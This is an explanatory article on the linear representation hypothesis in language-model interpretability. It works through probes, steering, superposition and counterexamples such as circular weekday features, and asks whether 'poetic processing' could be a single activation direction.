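# The linear representation hypothesis, and how to test whether a mode such as poetic processing is a direction in a model's activations

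## What is a direction in a language model's activations?

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in the space of their internal activations. Here, a concept is any property of a text that a model might represent, such as being angry or being in French. The hypothesis belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained models. Lee, Canby and colleagues found in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that a substantial share of the papers that use the phrase assume the hypothesis to justify a method.

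### From text to a point in space

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model holds a learned list of numbers, the token's embedding. A list of numbers is a vector, and a vector fixes a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries: two numbers fix a point on a map, three a point in a room. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, lists the lengths for a range of models. The smallest GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token, LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B use 4,096, LLaMA-2 70B uses 8,192 and GPT-3 uses 12,288. (These are all old models by now. The developers of GPT-4 and the early Claude models never disclosed the figure.)

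A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes each token's embedding through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stack as a series of additions. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. The running vector, which they call the residual stream, is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. One kind of computation, attention, also moves information from one token's residual stream to another's, so the vector for "bank" depends on whether a river or a loan was mentioned earlier. After the last layer, a matrix multiplication turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

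An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a poem of 100 tokens produces 9,600 activations, each a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions.

There is no reason to expect each number in a residual stream activation to have its own meaning, for example, that the 217th number stands for sadness. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and rotate every weight matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The axes are therefore arbitrary, but lengths and angles stay the same under such a rotation, so researchers look for directions instead of reading the numbers one by one.

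### Projection and cosine, worked in three dimensions

Suppose a model used only three numbers per token, and its activation for some word were **a** = (3, 4, 12). A direction is a line through the space, specified by a vector of length one. Suppose the model's direction for sadness is **u** = (0.6, 0.8, 0), whose length is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For **a** and **u** it is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 12 × 0 = 5. Because **u** has length one, this number is the projection of **a** onto **u**, or how far the activation lies along the direction. A second activation, **b** = (4, −3, 12), is as long as **a**, but its dot product with **u** is 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0, so **b** and **u** are orthogonal, or at right angles. A third, (−3, −4, 12), gives −5, which puts it on the opposite side, where cheerful words might be.

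The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. **a** has length √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13, so its cosine with **u** is 5/13, or about 0.38. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, 0 that they are orthogonal, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Doubling **a** would double its projection to 10 but leave the cosine at 0.38. The projection therefore measures how much sadness an activation contains, while the cosine shows whether two directions are the same.

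Researchers don't know **u** in a real model, so they have to estimate it, often by comparing activations on two contrasting groups of texts. They then use it mainly for probing and steering. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, which is a dot product. Steering means adding a vector to activations while the model runs, to see how its output changes. For example, adding 5**u** to **b** gives (7, 1, 12), whose projection is 5, the same as that of **a**.

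### Kings, queens and an early warning

The idea is older than the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied a recurrent network, an earlier design that processes text one word at a time. They trained it to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news, then examined the vectors it had learned for individual words. The difference between the vectors for "apple" and "apples" was about the same as the difference between those for "car" and "cars". The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", was very close to the vector for "queen". If adding the same difference vector to the vector for any masculine word gives the vector for its feminine counterpart, then gender is a direction.

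They tested the idea on 8,000 grammatical questions of the form "good is to better as rough is to what?". The method computes better − good + rough and searches the vocabulary for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. Their largest vectors, which were not trained to solve analogies, got 39.6% right. Guessing from the vocabulary of 82,000 words would get a small fraction of one percent.

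Scores on analogy questions rose quickly. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) fitted word vectors to counts of which words occur near each other, and the vectors reached 75% on a set of 19,544 questions. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) then introduced a larger and better balanced test, with 99,200 questions about 40 relations. GloVe vectors trained separately for that paper scored 28.5% on the new test but 80.4% on the old one, so weaker vectors cannot explain the drop.

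The choice of questions can affect the score on an analogy test. More than half of the old test's semantic questions concerned the relation between countries and their capitals. On the new test, the best vectors that Gladkova and colleagues built from word counts scored 77% on questions about capitals, 25% on questions about male and female (the relation behind king and queen), and 0% on questions that pair an animal with its shelter.

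Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found a different fault that matters more here. The usual search excludes the three words in the question as possible answers. When Linzen allowed them, the nearest word was the starting word in 93% of cases. In the famous example, king − man + woman would be nearest to "king". Linzen also tried leaving out the difference vector and returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word. For plurals, this still gave 70% accuracy, and subtracting the difference vector instead of adding it gave 45%. Because a word and its plural lie close together, a method can find the right answer without any consistent direction between them.

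Across all categories, the full method scored 36 percentage points higher than the nearest-neighbour baseline in the same vectors, so the directions were not an illusion. The baseline was needed to show how much of the score came from the direction.

### More concepts than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) extended the claim from word vectors to neural networks in general. Lee and colleagues, who credit them with popularising the name "linear representation hypothesis" in machine learning, counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

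In a linear representation, each concept *i* has a direction W*ᵢ*, and the activation is a sum in which each direction counts as strongly as its concept is present:

activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

A sad text in French would add a certain amount of the sadness direction and a certain amount of the French one. The claim is narrower than it may look. Working out that a text is sad can take a long and thoroughly nonlinear computation; only the step from the concept to the vector has to be linear. (Several formal versions of the hypothesis exist, and they do not all claim the same thing.)

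Elhage and colleagues argue that training would store concepts along directions mainly because later layers can then use them easily. A typical network layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can pick out a concept in a single step if an earlier layer stored that concept along a direction. Other formats would need more steps. This argument makes linear storage plausible but doesn't prove it, and they call the general inefficiency of nonlinear formats an intuition.

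A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that can discuss tax law and sonnets surely needs to represent more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in a very small network that had to compress five concepts into two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, so a concept present at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 of its neighbour.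 They call this overlap interference, and it is tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved a theorem about this trade-off in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose that no text involves more than *k* of *m* concepts at a time. If the overlap between any two directions is below ε/*k*, then the concepts that are present can disturb the reading of any one concept by at most *k* × ε/*k* = ε. All *m* directions can fit into a number of dimensions that grows as *k*² log *m*, and the paper proves that linear probes cannot do much better. For a fixed *k*, the number of concepts that a layer can hold therefore grows exponentially with its width, but doubling *k* roughly quadruples the dimensions needed.

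That result is about what a layer could store. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) analysed four families of trained, open language models and found strong superposition in all of them. They predicted that the squared overlap between vectors would be inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, and the models matched this prediction.

### How close to a right angle are two random directions?

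Overlapping directions can coexist because two directions picked at random in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal.

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the standard deviation of the cosine between a fixed direction and a random vector of length one. If we rotate the axes so that the fixed direction becomes the first axis, the cosine is the vector's first entry. The squares of the vector's *d* entries add up to 1, and all the entries have the same distribution, so each square is 1/*d* on average. The first entry is as likely to be negative as positive, so its average is zero and its standard deviation is 1/√*d*.

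The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. For *d* = 3 this is 0.58, so a cosine of 0.5 is unremarkable in three-dimensional space. For *d* = 768 it is 0.036, and for *d* = 4,096 it is about 0.016. More than 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within three standard deviations of zero, according to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026). At 4,096 dimensions, that means a cosine between −0.047 and 0.047, or an angle within three degrees of a right angle.

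A cosine of 0.01 between two concept directions in a 4,096-dimensional model is not evidence that the model represents the concepts separately, because two random directions would typically have a cosine about that small. Lee and colleagues describe how this observation weakened a prominent piece of support for the hypothesis, the finding that independent concepts have orthogonal directions. A cosine of 0.3, however, is about 19 standard deviations from zero, which is too large to attribute to chance.

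A cosine much higher than random vectors would give may still mean very little, because real vectors are not random. Luisto compared every pair of token embeddings in several models. The average cosine was 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT, an older model. Judged against random vectors, an average pair of GPT-2's tokens would therefore count as strongly related. More likely, nearly all the vectors share a component. Luisto measured only the input embeddings, but the same problem could occur in later layers.

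Directions may also overlap because their concepts are related. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models use the alignment between directions to encode how concepts relate, based on a fairly small set of concepts with human ratings. So 1/√*d* works best as a floor. A cosine well above it shows that two directions have something in common, but doesn't identify what they share.

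The concepts so far have been small, such as plural, female or sad. Poetic processing would be a broader mode that lasts over many tokens and shapes how the model reads or writes, whatever the topic. The model would use it for a poem about a tax return or a poem about the sea, but not for a prose essay about the sea. Could a mode like this also be a direction, and how could we test that?

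## What exactly does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

The claim that models represent concepts as directions could mean that every concept has a direction or only that some do. It also doesn't specify what counts as having a direction. Whether poetic processing could be a direction depends on the answers to both questions.

### All concepts, or some?

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all or the vast majority of the concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some or many are.

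Smith, who worked on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the evidence supported the weak version well but the strong version was speculative. Finding many examples doesn't establish the strong version, because researchers find them with methods that look for directions and could miss concepts stored in another way. Smith also doubted that a network needs an explicit representation of everything it knows. A chess program can move its knights correctly by combining many small heuristics, without storing the rule anywhere. Smith took this idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A language model might likewise write competent verse through many separate heuristics, without representing anywhere in its activations that the text is poetry.

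One clear counterexample refutes the claim that all concepts are directions, and Lee and colleagues list several, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A handful of exceptions would not refute the claim that the vast majority of concepts are directions. The weak version claims only that some concepts are directions, so it is compatible with any number of exceptions. In the discussion under the essay, Smith later granted that the uncontroversial evidence supports little more than the claim that "more than zero things are directions". By then, Smith had also become more confident that the strong version is wrong.

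So the strong version gives us reason to expect a direction for poetic processing, if models use such a concept at all, but it is probably false. The weak version is probably true, but it doesn't imply anything about whether poetic processing has a direction.

### Word pairs, probes and steering

Papers also disagree about what makes something a direction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three meanings in the literature:

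- **Subspace:** pairs of words that differ only in the concept all differ by the same vector, up to its length.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can measure the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

They proved that these claims are connected in a model's last layer. Let λ(x) be the final activation after the text x, and let γ(y) be the output vector of the word y, which the model uses to score y as the next word. The score is a dot product, and the probability of y grows exponentially with it:

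P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Gender is a direction in the subspace sense if there is one vector γ̄ such that

γ("queen") − γ("king") = α γ̄, with α > 0,

and the same holds for "woman" and "man" and every other such pair, each with its own α. The measurement claim then follows in one line. In the ratio of two probabilities the constant of proportionality cancels, so

log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x) · (γ("queen") − γ("king")) = α λ(x) · γ̄.

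The dot product of the activation with γ̄ therefore gives the log odds of "queen" over "king", up to the factor α, so γ̄ is a linear probe that needs no training. Park and colleagues point out that if French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained to recognise French could learn to respond to men as well, while a direction computed from pairs of translated words would not.

Intervention needs a second vector, λ̄, to add to the activation. Adding cλ̄ raises the log odds given above by cα λ̄ · γ̄, so it makes the output more feminine if c and λ̄ · γ̄ are positive. It does not affect another concept if the dot product of λ̄ with that concept's γ̄ is zero. Park and colleagues require a zero dot product for every concept that is causally separable from gender, meaning that the two can vary freely. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, because "king", "queen",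 "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because no word can be changed in both ways at once.

To get from γ̄ to λ̄, they replace the dot product. An inner product is any rule of a certain kind for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines which lengths and angles the vectors have. The ordinary dot product is one such rule. A causal inner product is a rule under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal, and Park and colleagues prove that it converts each concept's γ̄ into its λ̄. To estimate one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a causally separable one. Knowing that a random word is French, for example, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

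⟨u, v⟩ = u · Cov(γ)⁻¹ v, and therefore λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄.

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. This inner product equals the ordinary dot product taken after whitening, which stretches and squeezes the space until the output vectors spread equally in all directions.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, most of them from the analogy test of Gladkova and colleagues. They estimated each concept's direction as the average difference over many word pairs, and compared each pair with an average that left that pair out. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the pairs aligned with the direction much better than random pairs of words did. They also steered the model by adding the gender vector at the end of the phrase "Long live the". As they added more of it, "queen" became the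 most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

The comparison with random pairs is more informative than the steering experiment. Once the pair "king" and "queen" lines up with γ̄, the formulas guarantee that adding λ̄ will raise the odds of "queen" over "king", so the steering experiment adds less evidence than it first appears to. It does add some, because the formulas don't guarantee that "queen" will become more likely than every other word in the vocabulary.

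This theory applies only to the last layer. The derivation depends on λ(x) going straight into a dot product with the output vectors, whereas an activation from the middle of the model first passes through many nonlinear layers. Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers, and Lee and colleagues object to papers that cite the theory as if it covered them. Some of the algebra still holds at any layer. Adding αv to an activation raises its dot product with v by α times the squared length of v, but this is true of every vector, including a random one. It means that a probe's reading will change, but does not tell us whether the model will write anything different.

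The theory also requires pairs of single words, and suitable ones for "poetic" are hard to find. Pairs such as "o'er" and "over", or "ere" and "before", would give a direction for archaic diction, but many poems use no word that would look odd in prose. "Poetic" also has no single natural opposite, since a poem contrasts with a novel, a lab report and a chat between friends. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), removes the need for an opposite and covers concepts such as "is an animal". According to Lee and colleagues, the follow-up's theory is still limited to the last layer.

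### Random concepts are orthogonal too

Park and colleagues also reported that most pairs of their 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, as the theory predicts for causally separable concepts. In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Golechha and Nandi (2024) objected that such near-orthogonality appears almost everywhere. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024) expanded the argument in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*.

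They reused the code of the follow-up paper, which had found orthogonality among related categories such as animals and mammals. They first replaced the animals with emotions. Joy and sadness are opposites, so words for joy should have scored below zero along the sadness direction, but they clustered around zero. Next they made up five categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". They found the same orthogonality with these categories, and also with output vectors filled with random numbers instead of learned values.

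Golechha and colleagues attribute this to whitening. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words in its vocabulary, whitening could make all the output vectors exactly orthogonal, and the predicted right angles would hold for any categories, even arbitrary ones. Real models have far more words than dimensions, so the right angles are only approximate, but random directions would also be approximately orthogonal.

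The objection doesn't weaken the finding that word pairs for the same concept share a direction, because Park and colleagues compared those pairs with random ones. But it means that a right angle between a poetic direction and a rhyme direction would prove very little, especially after whitening, which made even joy and sadness look unrelated.

### A claim that an experiment could refute

Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. The answer can change with the model M, the location *l* in the model, the concept *f* and the collection of texts D, so a testable claim has to specify all four.

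Even small changes in how a concept is defined can affect the results. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes correctly classified stones as black or white only 62–75% of the time, but as "mine" or "yours" 99% of the time. Likewise, two studies of "gender" may have little in common if one changes "king" to "queen" and the other looks for stereotypes in sentences about nurses.

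They also distinguish two claims that papers often conflate. The first, which they call representation formation, is that a linear probe can recover a concept from the activations. The second, representation use, is that later computation depends on that representation when producing the output. A model might represent that a text is in stanzas but never use this information. A probe would still find it, so only an intervention can test for use.

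In their definition, a concept is readable at location *l* of model M over the texts D if there are weights W and a constant *b* such that

E₍ₓ∼D₎ [ ℓ( W emb(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε.

Here emb(x) is the activation for text x at that location, y(x) is the correct answer for that text, and ℓ is a penalty for getting it wrong. E is the average over texts drawn from D, and ε is the largest average penalty that still counts as success. For a yes-or-no concept with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula requires a linear probe to have an accuracy of at least 1 − ε.

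To test whether the model uses the representation, the researcher specifies an intervention *I* and replaces emb(x) with *I*(emb(x)) while the model runs. The model uses the representation if its output then changes as it would if the concept itself had changed.

For example, let M be LLaMA-2 7B, and let *l* be the residual stream after layer 16, averaged over the tokens of a passage. Let y(x) be 1 for a poem and 0 for prose, and let ε be 0.05. Let D consist of passages of 100 to 200 tokens, half from poems and half from essays on the same subjects, all printed as continuous paragraphs. The claim that poetry is readable, which could be false, is then that some vector *w* and number *b* make *w* · emb(x) + *b* positive for poems and negative for prose, with at most 5% errors over such passages. The matching claim about use, which could also be false, could be that removing the component along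 *w* while the model continues a poem makes it continue in prose, on the same subject and just as fluently.

The definition still leaves a lot to the researcher's judgement. With equal numbers of poems and essays, ε = 0.5 would make the first claim trivially true, because a probe that always output "poem" would pass. If every poem in D had line breaks and no essay did, a detector of line breaks would also pass. The definition can't prevent this, but readers can spot it if D is described in writing.

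A concept can also pass the test without being one direction. For a yes-or-no concept, W is a single row of weights, which defines one direction. If y(x) distinguished sonnets, ballads, free verse and prose, W would have several rows, and "poetic" could be readable without corresponding to any single row.

### Adding a vector and reading with one

The two claims about poetry use *w* both to read the activation and as a part of it to remove. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that this confuses two kinds of mathematical object, displacements and readouts. A displacement is a change from one activation to another, such as a difference of means, and can be added to activations. A readout is a set of probe weights that turns an activation into a number. In LLaMA-2 7B each is a list of 4,096 numbers, so researchers often compare the two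 by cosine, or add probe weights to activations as if the weights were a displacement.

A change of coordinates shows the difference. Suppose that a model has two numbers per activation, and that the displacement **v** and the readout **w** for some concept are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. Now multiply the first number of every activation by 4, and adjust the weights of all later layers so that the model's behaviour stays the same. An activation of (3, 2) becomes (12, 2). The displacement is a difference between activations, so it becomes (4, 1).

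The readout has to change the other way. It used to give 3 + 2 = 5 for that activation, and to give 5 again its weights must become (0.25, 1), since 0.25 × 12 + 1 × 2 = 5. In general, if activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix A, then

**v** becomes A**v**, while **w** becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀ**w**.

The cosine between (4, 1) and (0.25, 1) is 2/4.25, or about 0.47. The model behaves as before, but two vectors that used to coincide are now about 62 degrees apart. Steering with the probe weights also has a different effect, because adding (0.25, 1) in the new coordinates is the same as adding (0.0625, 1) in the old ones, which barely changes the first number.

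Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule converts readouts into displacements consistently under every invertible change of coordinates, except the rule that turns every readout into zero. A useful conversion requires choosing an inner product first. Rotations then preserve both cosines and the effect of adding probe weights. Scaling every coordinate equally preserves cosines but changes that effect. If every activation doubles, the weights halve, and adding them moves the activation only a quarter as far in the old units. Measuring the cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore requires weaker assumptions than steering with the probe's weights.

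How much this matters depends on the part of the model. In the last layer, multiplying every output vector by A and every final activation by (A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so Park and colleagues had to choose an inner product on other grounds. Attention compares tokens through the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector, and changing the coordinates of queries and keys in compensating ways also leaves the result unchanged. Yao and colleagues conclude that cosines among queries or among keys are not properties of what the model computes. Changing query and key coordinates doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there, and the residual stream is the better place to look for a poetic direction.

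One could also reply that training produces one particular set of weights, and that its angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this but want to see the same angles in several training runs before anyone generalises from them. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give some reason to expect ordinary cosines to be informative. They show that gradient descent, the usual training method, can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, even though the training objective doesn't require it.

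A probe and a steering vector can also have a low cosine without any change of coordinates, because the directions of different concepts can overlap. Suppose that poetic processing adds **v** = (1, 0) to an activation and that line breaks add (3, 1). A text with an amount *p* of the first and *q* of the second has the activation (*p* + 3*q*, *q*). A probe with weights **w** = (1, −3) recovers *p* exactly, because *p* + 3*q* − 3*q* = *p*. The probe must be perpendicular to (3, 1) so that line breaks don't affect its output. Its cosine with **v** is therefore only 0.32, although **w** measures poetic processing exactly and **v** is exactly what poetic processing adds.

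The dot product **w** · **v** is a safer comparison because it stays the same under every invertible change of coordinates. In the earlier example, it was 2 both before and after the change. Here it is 1, so adding **v** raises the probe's "poetic" score by 1.

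## Does the hypothesis hold, and where does it fail?

One of the best-known results in favour of the hypothesis, from the Othello model mentioned earlier, began as evidence against it.

### The Othello model and the wrong concept

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on transcripts of Othello, where two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and capture discs by enclosing them. The model was trained only to predict legal next moves, from data that did not include the state of the board. They could recover the board state from the model's activations with small nonlinear networks, but linear probes did poorly, so they inferred that the representation was nonlinear.

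*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same model for a slightly different concept, whether each disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Accuracy in the earliest layer | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
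| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game is right 61.8% of the time, so the linear probe for colour in the earliest layer had learned almost nothing.

A little algebra shows why a linear probe for "mine" or "yours" succeeds and one for colour fails. Let *m* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be +1 when Black is the current player and −1 when White is. The colour of a disc is then *m* × *t*, with +1 for black. If the activation holds *m* and *t* along two directions, a linear probe can compute only a weighted sum of them. That is enough to recover *m*, but no weighted sum has the same sign as *m* × *t* in all four cases. A nonlinear probe can recover colour because it can multiply *m* and *t*.

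Nanda and colleagues also flipped discs in the model's representation of the board by adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations. In 1,000 test positions, they compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' more complicated method.

Later work mostly supports the relabelling. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the new linear probe worked even on a one-layer Othello model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) warns that probes can pick up spurious correlations, but its tests on models from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 also support the view that they learn the board. The board does not fully explain how the model finds legal moves, though. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the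 game, the model often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right.

So a failed probe may only mean that the experimenter chose the wrong concept. A probe for "poem" could fail in a model that has a direction for "the next line has to rhyme". But as Lee and colleagues point out, anyone can explain away any failure of the hypothesis by redefining the concept afterwards. The Othello relabelling is convincing because it passed tests that it could have failed, on new games and on edited boards.

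### Two concepts with good support

Sentiment is more like poetic processing than a disc's colour is, because it can belong to a whole passage. Tigges and colleagues found a linear representation of sentiment in movie reviews in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, and Lee and colleagues list this among the cases that support the hypothesis. Steering also worked, with the best results in the middle layers.

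In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test on relations such as "Tokyo is part of Japan". They estimated a linear map from the smaller concept's activation to the larger concept's activation, then inverted it to get a direction for each larger concept. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

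On average across five domains in Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent 75% of the time. Steering, for example from "part of France" to "part of Germany", succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. Averaging the activations of all the children of a parent gave much worse directions, with 40% accuracy and 16% steering success.

Directions that identified a concept accurately did not always steer the output reliably. For animals and other organisms, the directions in Qwen3 14B identified the right parent 80% of the time but steered the output only 12% of the time.

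### Days of the week in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. When they grouped similar directions in these dictionaries, they found days and months arranged in order around circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

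If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same projection onto the first axis. A tilted axis can separate all seven days, but never in calendar order, because the projection onto any axis rises along half of the circle and falls along the other half. There is also no single "next day" vector, since moving from Monday to Tuesday requires adding (−0.38, 0.78), while moving from Thursday to Friday requires adding (0, −0.87).

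Both problems disappear in two dimensions. Rotating the plane by a seventh of a turn advances every day by one, and rotation is linear. Each day also has its own direction. The projection onto Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a linear probe with a threshold of 0.8 can pick out Tuesday. The day of the week is therefore linearly readable, even though the circle shows that it isn't a single direction. Engels and colleagues accept this, and call the circles linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

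They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 problems and Mistral 7B solved 31. In early layers, moving the activation to another day's position on the circle and setting the rest of the activation to its average changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also had the circles but solved only 8, so a model can have them and still fail at most of the problems.

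The newest test casts doubt on whether the circle of weekdays represents time continuously. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as they would on a continuous circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did.

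Gupta and colleagues then steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activations halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along the part of the early–late difference outside the ring's plane made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model had something like a direction for the time of day, nearly at right angles to the plane of the ring.

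When they steered around the ring from an early layer, the output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. They conclude that the ring is seven separate states. Weekdays are already discrete, so a continuous property such as colour might behave differently. Even so, if we draw a line from prose through free verse to sonnets, the points in between may not correspond to anything the model represents.

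### Numbers and line lengths

The representation of numbers mixes a line with circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models add numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted the activation for a number *a* with nine quantities:

*a*, and cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first term is a straight line and each of the four pairs is a circle, which together make a generalised helix. On the circle with T = 10, 38 and 48 are at the same point because they share a last digit, but the line separates them. Circles are convenient for addition because the model can add two numbers by adding their angles.

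To test the fit, they ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with one built from the nine quantities for the right number. In GPT-J this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. The helix did less well on multiplication, where a generic fit of the same size did better, so the helix is probably not the full representation.

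The direction along which the numbers vary most is roughly linear in *a*, so a researcher who looked only for a "size" direction would have found one and missed the circles.

The same thing happens with line length, which matters for verse. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines. They removed the line breaks from prose and rewrapped it at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. To predict a break, the model has to count the characters since the last one, infer the width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

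A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. But the average activations for the 150 possible counts formed a twisting curve rather than a line, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. The two findings are compatible, just as height can increase steadily along a coiled spring.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension would not be enough. First, keeping 150 counts far enough apart on a line would require some activations to be much longer than others, which transformers handle badly. Second, the model has to compare the count with the width. If each were a position on a line, a dot product would multiply the two numbers, and the result would keep growing as either one grew. If each lies on a curve, an attention head can rotate one curve to line up with the other, so that the dot product peaks when the count is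 slightly below the width.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the subspace that contains the curve mainly hurt the model's line-break predictions. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

Lines of verse usually end because of metre or rhyme rather than at a fixed width, so the model may not use the same mechanism to end them. It could still count their characters. A difference of means between poems in short lines and prose in long ones would then include a straight line across this curve, and removing one "line length" direction would leave information about line length in the other dimensions.

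### Position stored as magnitude

Circles, helices and counting curves all fit inside a subspace of a few dimensions. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a representation that cannot be described in terms of subspaces. They trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random tokens and repeat them. The smallest networks stored every token in the same space and marked each token's position in the sequence by the size of its vector.

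Here is a version with two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), in which the network multiplies the second token by 0.1 before adding it to the first:

- AA gives (1.1, 0)
- AB gives (1, 0.1)
- BA gives (0.1, 1)
- BB gives (0, 1.1)

The first token is easy to read, because it is A whenever the first number is above 0.5. But the four points lie on a straight line, and the second token is A, B, A, B in the order listed, a pattern no linear probe can separate. The network has to identify the first token and subtract it before it can read the second, which is why Csordás and colleagues compare the representation to an onion.

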